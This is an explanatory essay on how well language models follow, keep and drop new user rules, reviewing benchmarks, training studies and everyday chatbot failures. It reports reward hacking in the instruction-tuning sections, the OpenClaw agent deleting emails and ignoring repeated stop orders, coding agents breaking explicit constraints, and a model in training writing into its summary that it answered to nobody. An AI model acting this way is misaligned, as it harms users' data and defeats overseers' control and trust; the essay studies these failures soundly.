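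The wording of the request greatly affected the probability that a model would end its reply immediately, but not enough to produce silence. Among 60 prompts, "Your response should be empty" raised that probability to 0.58% in one of the models. A more elaborate request raised it to 3.34% in Gemma-2-2b, more than 200 million times the typical figure, but the model still began a new line instead of stopping. The instruction therefore strongly affected the right token, but that token's probability was extremely low to begin with.

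The blogger then trained Gemma-3-1b on requests for silence paired with empty replies. The probability that the model would end its reply immediately on such requests was 86% after five examples and 99.7% after ten. A version trained on nine examples stayed silent on 38 of the 60 prompts and still answered all 20 ordinary ones. The model evidently needed very little training to learn silence, which supports the idea that it had lacked practice.

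The explanation is plausible but unproven. The blogger says the training data had no empty replies but didn't check, and the two models tested are tiny by current standards. Results from two such models can't support the post's conclusion that prompting can't reliably produce a behaviour missing from training. A stronger test would search a published training set for empty replies, vary their number, and repeat the experiment on larger models.

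Silence is also an extreme case. Chatbots often begin replies with a question, so even without any rule, "Would" or "Do" should be far more likely as the first token than an end token. The marmalade rule should therefore require a much smaller shift in the model's predictions.

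## Experiments that change the training data

Researchers who train a model themselves choose which rules to train it on, so they know which rules are new to it and can test it on those. If training also improves the model's performance on the new rules, the training has generalised. These experiments give more direct evidence about generalisation than tests of finished chatbots, because people testing a finished chatbot rarely know whether a rule is new to it. The experiments' main weakness is that most of the recent ones used models with 8 billion weights or fewer.

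### Early methods

Instruction tuning, an early form of post-training, trains a model on many tasks phrased as instructions. Google trained its Flan-PaLM models on about 1,800 such tasks. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (Wei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) tested these models on eleven tasks outside that set, with a few worked examples in each prompt. The version with 62 billion weights averaged 74.3%, compared with 42.4% for guessing. When the researchers replaced meaningful labels such as "positive" with arbitrary ones such as "foo", its average fell to 57.0%, even though the prompt still contained an instruction and the examples showed what each label meant.

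Wei and colleagues then trained the models further on 22 sets of classification tasks. They removed the instructions and replaced the labels with random numbers, words or strings of letters, so a model could do the tasks only by working out from the examples what each label meant. After this symbol tuning, the same model scored 71.4% on the eleven new tasks, with labels that weren't used in training. This is fairly close to learning that "marmalade" means "ask questions", except that the model learns the meaning from examples instead of a stated rule.

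The models also got better at following flipped labels, which symbol tuning never included. Before the tuning, they mostly kept to the labels' ordinary meanings and scored far below chance. Afterwards, their accuracy was 26.5 to 34 points higher, but on average this was still only about chance. So the training made the models rely less on the ordinary meanings without making them reliably follow the flipped ones. The smallest model, with 8 billion weights, also got worse at ordinary tasks with meaningful labels, falling from 63.9% to 57.6%.

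*Llama 2* (2023) reports that early versions of Meta's chatbot tended to stop following an instruction after a few turns. To fix this, Meta's researchers used a method they called Ghost Attention. They attached an instruction to every user message in a conversation and had the model write replies. They then deleted the instruction from all but the first message and trained the model to give the same final reply. The training instructions covered hobbies, languages and public figures, such as "Act as Napoleon".

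The trained model reportedly followed its instructions for more than 20 turns. It also followed "Always answer with Haiku", a kind of instruction it wasn't trained on, though the evidence for this is a sample conversation. However, Li, Liu and colleagues saw Llama 2's largest chat model drift from its instructions within eight rounds. Meta's researchers suggested also training the model to accept a change of instruction partway through a conversation, which a mode switch requires, but they hadn't yet done so.

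### Familiar rules and new ones: IFEval and IFBench

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of about 500 prompts with 25 types of rule that a program can check, such as "write in more than 400 words". By 2025, even some models with 2 billion weights scored over 80%, and developers had begun to generate training examples from the same types of rule. A model could therefore score highly because it was good at following instructions in general, or only because it had practised these 25 types of rule.

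*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench to distinguish the two. The team collected 58 new types of rule, some from people who had tried them on chatbots and some written to test basic skills such as counting and copying. They kept only rules that a short program could check, and attached most of them to unreleased requests from real conversations. People then checked that each rule made sense with its request. One rule, which requires two statements for every question, loosely resembles the marmalade rule.

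GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50% on the new rules. *STAIF* (2026) used the same strict marking for IFEval and IFBench. GPT-4.1 scored 87.8% on IFEval and 38.7% on IFBench, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 86.4% and 39.7%.

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval, learning its particular rules rather than a general skill. That probably explains part of the gap in scores between the two benchmarks, but the new rules are also harder. They include writing ten palindromes and alternating between words with odd and even numbers of syllables, which few people could do in a first draft. The gap therefore doesn't separate the effect of newness from that of difficulty. Giving a model the same test before and after training avoids this problem.

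### Practice with automatic checkers

For training, Pyatkin and colleagues wrote another 29 types of rule, called IFTrain, and combined them with IFEval's 25. In most experiments they used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts. They trained the model by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model wrote 16 replies to each prompt, a program checked which rules each reply obeyed, and the training algorithm made the better replies more likely. The table shows the results for Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion weights.

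| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (practised rules) | 81.1% | 92.2% |
| IFBench (new rules) | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| IFBench, rules about words | 7.0% | 48.1% |
| IFBench, rules about sentences | 13.3% | 36.7% |
| IFBench, rules about format | 35.2% | 64.3% |
| IFBench, rules about counting | 45.3% | 53.1% |

The model clearly improved on rules outside its training set, but some of those rules closely resembled ones it had trained on. IFTrain and IFBench both contain a rule that a keyword must be a particular word of a particular sentence, in nearly identical wording. Other pairs are similar, such as a rule to include one palindrome and a rule to include ten. The 19-point gain is therefore good evidence of transfer to similar rules but weaker evidence of transfer to unfamiliar ones.

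In one variation on the experiment, a model was trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and then tested on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained on mismatched ranges like this did consistently worse than models trained on the tested range. Training on a wider range that included the tested one worked about as well as training on the tested range alone, and often better. Training on up to five or six rules at once also improved results, although no test prompt contained more than three.

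Models needed direct training on some kinds of rule more than on others. Removing all the training rules about letter case, or all those about format, barely changed the IFEval score, while removing those about length or keywords lowered it more. *VerIF* (2025) reports a similar pattern after training on five kinds of rule. The model improved on most kinds of IFEval rule, including kinds it had not been trained on, but improved more on those it had.

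Training method mattered more for familiar rules than for new ones. Pyatkin and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with preference training, which shows a model pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely. Both methods started from the same version of Tülu 3 and used the same prompts. Reinforcement learning scored ten points higher on IFEval, which tests the familiar rules (89.7% against 79.7%), but only about one point higher on IFBench, which tests the new ones (30.6% against 29.3%).

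They also tested a short conversation in which the user makes a request, gets a reply, and then asks for a rewrite that follows a rule. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights scored 71.7% on IFBench's rules in this format after training on only single messages, and 68.6% after training on the conversations instead. So a model doesn't seem to need training in this format to follow a rule that applies to its next reply. The experiment doesn't test whether the model would still follow the rule several turns later.

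### Obeying the rule and neglecting the request

In one example, a user asks how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise its profit, and adds rules about length, highlighting and keywords. A model trained with automatic checkers repeated the keywords in bold throughout its reply and never mentioned prices. The checkers tested only the rules, so the model had learned to satisfy the checkers without helping the user, which researchers call reward hacking.

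The Tülu model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues then added a second reward for overall quality. This raised the AlpacaEval score to 31.6 but left the IFBench score at 30%, with most of the gain on new rules lost.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found the same problem in five set-ups with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Training with checkers raised the average IFBench score from 27.0% to 44.9%, but answer quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. When a model passed a rule it had failed before training, its answer was about two points worse on average, so some of the apparent progress in following rules came from neglecting the request.

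They explain the problem with Bayes' rule. For a request x, a rule c and a reply y,

P(y | x, c) ∝ P(c | x, y) × P(y | x).

The first factor on the right concerns whether the reply obeys the rule, and the second concerns how natural the reply is as a response to the request. A checker rewards only the first. Simply adding a reward for the second also failed, because the model learned to write repetitive text, which is easy to predict.

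Yoon and colleagues therefore gave a bonus only to replies whose likelihood under the untrained model fell in a middle range. A reply had to be at least as likely as the model's own attempt at the request with the rule, but no likelier than its ordinary reply without the rule. The IFBench score rose to 34.6% and quality stayed at about 4.6, so models that also had to keep answering properly kept slightly less than half of the original gain.

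In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) compared two sets of training rules, IFTrain and LIFT-Train, on Qwen2.5-7B. In LIFT-Train, the model has to write documents that follow rules for particular sections, such as writing one section in German, and is also rewarded for including the required content.

| Test | Before | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2% | 76.4% | 72.3% |
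| IFBench | 27.0% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3% | 45.1% | 82.2% |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2% | 37.4% | 40.1% |
| ComplexBench | 32.4% | 31.6% | 32.7% |

IFTrain led to more obvious reward hacking than LIFT-Train. With IFTrain, the median reply shrank from 114 words to 28.5, and some replies consisted of little more than the required keywords. LIFT-Train largely avoided this, which Goldstein and colleagues attribute to the reward for content. Training on either one greatly raised the score on the benchmark made of similar rules but changed the other scores by a few points at most. Scores on the last two benchmarks, which use a wider range of rules, hardly changed.

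### StateWise: practice in dropping a rule

In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) trained models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B, to handle users who change their minds about the rules. IFTrain and LIFT-Train don't include such users. Software scripted conversations of four to eight turns in which a user adds, amends and revokes rules, and sometimes changes the subject before returning to the task. At most three rules applied at once. The software tracked which rules were active and which had ended, so small programs could check every reply.

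The model practised twelve types of rule, including all capitals, no commas, a word limit and a fixed closing phrase. Six other types appeared only in tests:

- no digits
- an exact number of sentences
- a title in brackets
- a postscript
- two alternative responses
- numbered sections

Before training, Varshney and Yadav tried simply asking the model to write down the current rules before each reply. Its list was right 0.3% of the time, and it then obeyed only 59% of the active rules, compared with 79% when it just replied. They went on to train it in three stages:

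1. The model practised following single rules, summarising a conversation as a list of active and revoked rules, and replying with the correct list in view.
2. It wrote its own lists and replies for new conversations. Varshney and Yadav trained it on the turns in which the list was exactly right and the reply obeyed every active rule and no revoked one.
3. They used preference training on 931 pairs of the model's own replies. In about 70% of the pairs, the rejected reply obeyed a revoked rule. In the rest, it broke an active one. The preferred reply always passed every check.

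They tested the model on 240 conversations with the twelve familiar types and on 300 conversations that mixed all 18. In the table, a conversation counts as a success only if every reply obeys all the active rules and no revoked ones. The relapse columns show the share of revoked rules the model still obeyed, excluding rules that replies often satisfy by accident.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Success, familiar | Relapse, familiar | Success, mixed | Relapse, mixed | Active rules obeyed, mixed |
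|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.5% | 11.0% | 29.0% | 13.0% | 79.9% |
| After stage 2 | 35.0% | 25.8% | 32.7% | 24.6% | 85.3% |
| After stage 3 | 55.4% | 4.2% | 37.0% | 9.4% | 83.4% |

After the second stage, the model listed the rules correctly on 92% of turns in the familiar conversations and 51% in the mixed ones. Some of the difference may arise because the model had to identify each rule by an exact code name and had never practised the names of the six new types. The model also obeyed more of the active rules than before, but relapse roughly doubled. It could correctly list a rule as revoked and then follow it anyway.

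Even practice on single messages, with no withdrawals, raised relapse in the mixed conversations from 13.0% to 16.4%. Varshney and Yadav infer that training a model to obey rules also makes them harder for it to drop. The second stage had filtered out every relapse, but a model that practises only on good replies isn't taught that a relapse is a mistake.

The third stage supplied that signal and took 17 minutes of training. Relapse fell below its original level on both sets of conversations, although the model's lists were no more accurate than before. The training had therefore improved how well the model acted on its lists. When Varshney and Yadav swapped the preferred and rejected replies in half of the pairs, the training had no effect. Training only on pairs about active rules raised relapse further, to 28.4%, so the improvement evidently came from practice in dropping rules.

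#### New rules, new wordings and another model

Two thirds of the rule types in the mixed conversations were familiar, so the overall scores don't show how well the model handled the new ones alone, and the breakdown of relapses by rule is more informative. After the second stage, the model relapsed most often on four rules, two of which it had never practised (using no digits and writing an exact number of sentences). The third stage cut relapses on each of the four by more than half, so practice in dropping some formatting rules carried over to others.

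The full training also helped with phrasings that hadn't appeared in training, raising success from 24.3% to 34.0% and lowering relapse from 16.8% to 13.4%. These changes are about as large as those in the mixed conversations, although the drop in relapse was only just distinguishable from chance. In a second training run of the same model, relapse fell from 12.4% to 9.7%, which could be due to chance. The drop was clearer for Qwen2.5-7B, from 23.0% to 14.4%.

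#### Lists without training, and side effects

For comparison, Varshney and Yadav gave the untrained Llama model a correct list of the active rules at every turn. Its success rate in the mixed conversations was 39.0%, slightly above the fully trained model's 37.0%, though it relapsed more often (14.8%). When they added the revoked rules under a "do not follow" heading, the relapse rate rose to 38.0%.

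Zhu's one-sentence note about a withdrawn rule had reduced relapse in Qwen3-8B, but Varshney and Yadav repeated the whole list of revoked rules at every turn. Constantly mentioning a rule may keep a small model following it, even when the mention is a prohibition. If so, the word "granite" has an advantage over "stop asking questions" because it ends the mode without naming the behaviour.

The training also lowered the model's score from 72.5% to 66.0% on IFEval and from 40.0% to 33.6% on the last turn of Multi-IF, where the user never withdraws a rule. Varshney and Yadav reversed nearly all of this loss by averaging the model's weights from before and after the training. The averaged model had the highest success rate in the mixed conversations (41.3%), but its relapse rate was 15.2%, no better than before training. The researchers suggest mixing ordinary instructions into the training data,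 but they didn't test this.

None of these experiments uses a trigger. StateWise comes closest to a mode switch, but its users revoke rules in plain words. A more direct experiment would train a model on many invented mode switches, then test it with new triggers and new modes, separately and together.

### Scores of closed models

Outsiders can't run such comparisons on closed models, and benchmark scores are a poor substitute. In May, Ai2 (2026), the institute that developed IFBench, listed scores of 82.9% for Grok 4.20, 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 75.9% for GPT-5.5. Three Claude models scored between 54% and 59%, including Opus 4.7, which ranked near the top on general ability. Ai2 wrote that IFBench, unlike most benchmarks, had not become saturated. A month later, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, dropped IFBench from its overall index because it no longer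 distinguished the leading models well enough. Grok 4.3 has the top score, 83.3%, on the company's running leaderboard, *IFBench Benchmark*.

The best scores have risen well above GPT-4.1's 39%, but the reason is uncertain. Ai2 had published IFBench's rules, along with a set of training rules and the programs to check them, so developers could have trained their models on either set. The models may also have become better at following new rules in general. Xu and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on both IFBench and their own harder benchmark of longer conversations. Each model's score on the longer conversations was 46% to 67% of its IFBench score.

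Yoon and colleagues also found that leading models with higher IFBench scores tended to answer the requests less well. When DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in its reply, it replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4." The judges gave this reply 2 out of 10, compared with 9.3 for its answer without the rule. Some models with low IFBench scores may therefore be giving more weight to the request.

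Outsiders can still check whether a rule goes against a model's habits, as Canaverde and colleagues did. *Harness-IF* (2026) applies this idea to 12 versions of leading models working as coding assistants. Each followed rules that went against its usual behaviour 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points less often than it followed rules overall. The gap between rules that went against habit and rules that didn't is larger, because the overall score includes both.

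The training experiments suggest scoring a closed model's reply to "Marmalade." separately from its reply to "Granite.", because training in following rules improves performance on similar new rules but can make it harder for small models to drop a rule. Stronger models seem to have learned to both follow and drop rules, since two of them never relapsed in Zhu's programming tests. If a closed model kept asking questions after "Granite.", that would be weak evidence of a permanent limit, because a few minutes of the right training cut relapse by more than half in a model with 8 billion weights.

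## Observations of chatbots in everyday use

Outsiders can watch what ChatGPT does, although they can't retrain it or look inside it. Reports from everyday use also cover software around the model that most experiments leave out, such as settings pages and the programs that shorten long conversations. But these reports are harder to interpret than experiments. A user usually reports one conversation, chosen because it went wrong, and can't see the system message or tell whether the company has changed the model since the day before.

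Complaints are also weak evidence of how common a failure is. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) cites an estimate that ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. At that volume, a failure that affects one message in a million would happen 2,600 times a day.

### ChatGPT and the em dash

The em dash is the long dash that sets off part of a sentence. ChatGPT used so many that readers came to treat them as a sign of machine-written text, and many users told it to stop using them. A ban on em dashes is simpler than a mode switch because it has no trigger and no end, but it goes against a strong habit from training.

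In *ChatGPT's failure to follow persistent instruction relating to long em dashes*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that ChatGPT repeatedly confirmed a ban on em dashes and then broke it in the same conversation. Another user, in *Please make it stop using em dashes!*, found that the dashes came back two drafts after each reminder. That thread also includes an apology from ChatGPT that contains two more em dashes, which is good evidence that the model broke the rule. In the apology, ChatGPT blamed the style guides in its training, but this is poor evidence of the cause because a model has no record of its training to consult.

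One user in the thread compared GPT-4o with a ChatGPT persona called Monday. GPT-4o, given no instruction about dashes, used 5 em dashes in one essay and 8 in another. Monday, told that any em dash would mean failure, used none in two essays. Since the user changed both the chatbot and the prompt, the result doesn't show which change caused the difference.

Some failures may have come from ChatGPT's settings rather than the model. ChatGPT has a settings page for custom instructions, which are meant to apply to every conversation. According to OpenAI's November announcement of a new model, *GPT‑5.1* (2025), changes to these instructions had previously applied only to conversations that began afterwards. A user who added a ban there in the middle of a chat would have seen no effect in that chat.

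OpenAI also announced that GPT-5.1 followed custom instructions better. According to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, then posted that if users banned em dashes in their custom instructions, ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do". Some users replied with examples of dashes that appeared anyway. In its own post, OpenAI claimed only that ChatGPT had become better at avoiding them, according to heise online's *Sam Altman*. The users' examples contradict only Altman's claim. Both claims concern instructions entered on the settings page, so they don't cover a rule that a user types into a conversation.

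In a controlled test for *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) had models write essays of about 1,000 words on ten everyday topics, first without restrictions, then with a ban on formatting such as headings and lists, and finally with an added ban on em dashes. The table shows how many em dashes the models used per 1,000 words.

| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
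|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| No formatting | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| No formatting or em dashes | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When told to use no em dashes, GPT-4.1 used two thirds fewer, but it still used about four per essay, which is more than the average of 3.23 per 1,000 words in eight published essays by people. As with the requests for silence, the instruction had a large effect, but the model did not fully obey it. A user would probably complain that the model had ignored the instruction. When Freeburg asked for essays of 5,000 words, GPT-4.1 used nearly seven em dashes per 1,000 words despite the ban.

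Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest success, going from more than eight em dashes to none. GPT-5.4 also reached zero, but it rarely used them in the first place. Freeburg sent single requests directly to the models, so the test doesn't show whether a ban lasts through a conversation or how well ChatGPT's settings page works.

By September 2026, some models had almost stopped using em dashes. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, reports counts by the marketing agency Graphite, which gave every model the same prompt and didn't ask for any habit to be suppressed. Claude Opus 5.5 used 0.015 em dashes per 1,000 words, compared with 2.92 for Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra was also well below the human rate. A ban on em dashes is therefore now a poor test of whether these models can override a habit. A better test would ban something the model still overuses,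 such as one of the 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns that Graphite found Opus 5.5 used at least twice as often as human writers did.

### After one broken reply

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.1 includes a demonstration in which a user writes "Always respond with six words" and then asks where to travel. The older GPT-5 suggested Japan in six words but then added several more sentences. Its next reply returned to six words. GPT-5.1 Instant kept to six words in all three of its replies. OpenAI chose this example to advertise the newer model, and three replies are too few to estimate a failure rate. A later announcement, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), describes a new default model that makes better use of what users have already told it. A model could improve at using such background information without getting better at following a lasting rule.

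ChatGPT followed two custom instructions for months before breaking both in one sentence, according to Lowry's undated blog post *Is My AI Getting Snarky?* The instructions banned the word "akin" and replaced "it's important to note" with "please note". The reply that broke them began "It's important to note" and went on to promise not to use the word "akin". Lowry wondered whether ChatGPT was getting worse, but a small, constant error rate could also explain the failure. If one reply in 1,000 breaks a rule, someone who gets ten replies a day will wait about 100 days on average for the first failure.

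In *Prompting*, an undated post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes telling a model to "only say yes", which it did. The user then edited one of its replies, apparently to a question about whether it was an animal, so that the reply broke the rule. From then on, the model answered questions about its identity honestly but kept replying "yes" on other subjects.

A commenter suggested that the edited reply had served as an example of when the rule didn't apply. That fits the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, in which inserting wrong answers into a transcript made later errors more likely. But their experiment used the same task at every turn, so it couldn't test whether such an effect stays within one subject.

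Other people in the thread got different results. One, who seems to have put the rule in a system message, found that the model ignored the edited reply, even with GPT-3.5. Another made GPT-4 say only "no" and couldn't get it back to normal after 30 exchanges, whereas the original user had cancelled the "yes" rule with one message. Wording mattered too, since "only speak yes" didn't work at all. These users varied the model, the rule and perhaps its position in the transcript, and each reply also depends partly on chance, so it isn't clear why their results differed.

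A proper test would start from many copies of one conversation, alter a reply in half of them, and then ask the same questions in every copy. For the marmalade rule, the altered reply could be a plain statement about boiling eggs instead of a question. If the chatbot then answered cooking questions with statements in the altered copies, but still answered travel questions with questions, the effect would be real and limited to one subject.

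### Compaction and lost instructions

Sometimes a model breaks a rule because the rule is no longer in its input. This is a particular risk for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, because their transcripts also fill up with whatever the tools return, such as the text of emails. The usual remedy is compaction, which Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, describes as summarising everything so far to make room for more. It works in four steps:

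1. The transcript approaches the largest size that the model can process.
2. A model writes a summary of the conversation and the work done so far.
3. The software replaces the older messages with the summary.
4. The model continues from the summary and any messages that follow it.

Suppose the summary of a conversation under the marmalade rule is "The user asked about the capital of Australia and how to boil an egg." The model now bases its reply on this summary instead of the full transcript. A conversation that never contained the rule could have the same summary, and any given reply would be equally likely in both cases. The model therefore has no information about the rule unless the software lets it look up the old messages.

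For a simple ban, a summary of the conversation only has to include the rule, but for a mode switch it also has to include which mode is on. If the summary explains what "marmalade" and "granite" do but leaves out that the user has already written "marmalade", the model will go back to statements while the user still expects questions.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, reported that an agent called OpenClaw had started deleting emails after losing an instruction. Yue had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until told. In the posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue explains that the inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction", which lost the instruction. Yue wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on until Yue ran to the computer hosting it. Goldman (2026) reported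 in *Fortune* that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails.

Compaction is a plausible cause, but Yue's account doesn't prove it. Another user suspected leftover instructions to be proactive, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Yue had deleted all the ones she found beforehand but acknowledged that some might have remained. Settling this would require reading the summary or rerunning the task on the same inbox with and without compaction. Compaction also doesn't easily explain why the agent ignored Yue's orders to stop, because she sent them after the original instruction had been lost. The orders may not have reached the model while it was working through a series of commands, or the model may have disregarded them.

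Goldman reports that the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. If that inbox was too small to trigger compaction, the trial could have run indefinitely without exposing the problem. A test of the marmalade rule that stops after 20 short messages would also miss any failure caused by compaction.

Models can also add instructions to their summaries that nobody gave them. In September 2026 Willison quoted an OpenAI report about a model in training that was updating software. When the model summarised its work, it added that it was free of the roles that bind other chatbots and didn't answer to corporations or governments. OpenAI saw no change in how the model then did its task, and the model left the addition out of a later summary. The company described such cases as extremely rare and said this one came from a different training run than the one that produced the final GPT-6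 Astra.

### Complaints and broken instructions in conversation logs

Unlike single cases, large collections of real conversations can show how often chatbots fail, but counting complaints misses most failures. Potts and Sudhof had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. It found at least one failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no open sign that anything was wrong. Many users had no chance to, because 63% of all the conversations contained only one user message. Among failed conversations with more than one user message, 50% had no such sign. People interviewed for *Feedback by Design* (2026) also described restarting a conversation or switching to another chatbot when theirs failed, which leaves no complaint in the log.

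Programmers object far more often. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents. Users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. Pushback includes every correction, rejection and report that something didn't work, so these figures don't measure how often agents ignored instructions. Sessions can still succeed despite pushback, and a language model rated 87.5% of all sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for success.

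Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, sorted developers' objections to coding agents by type. They used 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026, some of them from an earlier version of SWE-chat. GPT-5.4 identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, and in 38.33% of these the agent had violated an explicit constraint. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to, even when the developer complained repeatedly. The 38.33% is a share of objections, not a failure rate. It works out to about 30 recorded violations per 100 sessions, but a single session can contain several, and the count omits violations that nobody objected to.

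Tang and colleagues attribute 4.91% of these violations to an agent's default behaviour overriding a stated preference, but the true share may be higher. They attribute another 73.68% to "instruction-following failure", a label that mostly restates the problem and could easily include cases of default behaviour. The labels for causes were also among the least reliable, matching the experts' in 72% of a sample. Over time, complaints of all kinds became less common while constraint violations made up a growing share of them, so these trends alone don't show whether violations became more or less frequent.

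A better method is to compare each conversation with the instructions the chatbot was given, whether or not anyone complained. In *EduWild*, Liu, Xiao et al. (2026) did this for 900 conversations with 35 chatbots that teachers in higher education had set up for students and colleagues. In 53.8% of conversations, the chatbot skipped a step that the teacher's instructions required, in 16.6% it crossed a boundary the teacher had set, and in 10.1% it made a factual error. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the labelling, and its labels closely matched those of two human annotators on a sample of 45 conversations.

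These rates probably overstate how often a chatbot would break the marmalade rule, because the median set of instructions for these chatbots was 500 words long, and benchmark scores fall when several rules apply at once. The rates also can't be attributed to any one model. The conversations took place between February 2025 and July 2026, but the dataset records only the model each chatbot was using when the researchers exported the data. For most chatbots that was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which didn't exist when the first conversations happened.

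Liu and colleagues then ran a controlled comparison with ten of the chatbots and 200 college students, who played the intended users. Half the students used the original chatbots. For the other half, software extracted the teacher's requirements into a list and included it in the model's input at every turn, along with advice on avoiding six common failures. The chatbots skipped a required step in 43.9% of conversations in the first group and 32.2% in the second, and crossed a boundary in 12.1% and 5.0%, respectively.

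## What success and failure show about generalisation beyond the training data

Some sceptics treat a chatbot's failure to follow a trigger-word rule as evidence about language models in general. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A system that only reproduces patterns from its training text can't apply a rule that is absent from that text.
2. Chatbots fail to apply such rules.
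3. Therefore, chatbots only reproduce patterns from their training text.

Even if a chatbot that can't apply new rules would fail to follow a trigger-word rule, failing to follow one doesn't show that a chatbot can't apply new rules. It might have failed because of a strong habit, an unclear instruction or a shortened transcript.

The argument works better as a claim about probabilities. Let R be the hypothesis that a chatbot only reproduces patterns, and G the hypothesis that it can generalise beyond them. By Bayes' rule, a failure changes the odds as follows:

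odds of R against G after the failure = odds before × P(failure | R) / P(failure | G).

Suppose a chatbot would fail at a new rule 95% of the time if R is true and 50% of the time if G is true. With these invented numbers, a failure multiplies the odds of R by 1.9, while a success multiplies the odds of G by 10. One success is then much stronger evidence than one failure, provided the rule was absent from the training text.

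Whether the first premise is true also depends on what counts as a pattern. If a pattern is a particular sequence of words, the premise is plainly true, but a chatbot that only repeated sequences could hardly hold a conversation. The premise is false if patterns include abstract ones such as "when someone says X, do Y until they say Z", because a system that had learned this pattern could follow the marmalade rule even if the rule was not in its training data.

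### Tests with invented functions and altered puzzles

Critics have tried tests of this kind since the early days of ChatGPT. In the blog post *ChatGPT*, a programmer made up a "Glibolia function" that treated odd and even numbers differently. ChatGPT applied the new rule correctly once, turning 16 into 8. The programmer then asked it to apply the function seven times, starting from 1, and to give only the answer. ChatGPT listed the steps anyway and got them wrong, halving 644 but turning 12 into 66. The programmer mainly wanted to know whether ChatGPT could work through steps without writing them down, rather than whether it could apply a new rule.

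Scientific American's *You Can Probably Beat ChatGPT at These Math Brainteasers. Here's Why* describes a puzzle about missiles in which the starting distance is irrelevant. ChatGPT got it wrong until the reporter pointed out the irrelevant number, then made the same mistake when the reporter changed the missiles to boats and used new numbers. A sceptic would predict this failure to apply the hint to a nearly identical problem. But the article also presents the view that a network might learn logic itself from enough examples of logical thinking.

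François Chollet, who designed the ARC series of abstract puzzles, has made the sceptical case more systematically. In 2019, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), he proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills rather than by how skilled it already is. Enough training examples can make a system skilled at almost anything, so skill alone is weak evidence of how it would handle something new. By this standard, a chatbot that had practised a million similar rules would show skill by following the marmalade rule, but not much ability to adapt.

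The foundation argues that language models that don't write out their reasoning are limited to memorising and "interpolative retrieval", and can't do even simple tasks that are unlike any they have seen. It credits reasoning models with some real ability to adapt, but mainly in fields they already know well and where software can check the answers.

### Why rare tasks are harder

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) made the more modest claim that language models, because they learn by predicting internet text, should do better at tasks that are common in that text than at rare tasks of the same complexity. They compared pairs of similar tasks, using simple prompts. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy.

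| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a message with every letter shifted | 3 places: 76% | 2 places: 2% |
| Make a word from a list of words | First letters: 76% | Second letters: 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse alphabetical order: 32% |
| Calculate | Multiply by 9/5 and add 32: 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31: 0% |

Explanations of ciphers often use a shift of three places because Julius Caesar did. Someone who could count back three letters could surely count back two, so GPT-4 must have relied on experience with particular shifts. The common calculation is the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

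The gap also nearly disappeared when both versions of a task were common. In a large public collection of web text, McCoy and colleagues found "alphabetical order" about 150 times as often as "reverse alphabetical order", but "ascending" and "descending" order about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions (82% and 80%).

Unusual answers were harder too. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of messages with a 13-place shift when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but 13% when it was an improbable string of words. The marmalade rule should therefore be somewhat hard, because few texts contain a rule like it and a question is an unusual answer to "How long should I boil an egg?"

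But McCoy and colleagues explicitly claim only that some tasks are harder for language models, not that the models can't do them. A follow-up study, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on some of the same tasks. The model did about equally well on the common and rare versions. When forming acronyms, it scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, though it wrote far more reasoning for the second letters.

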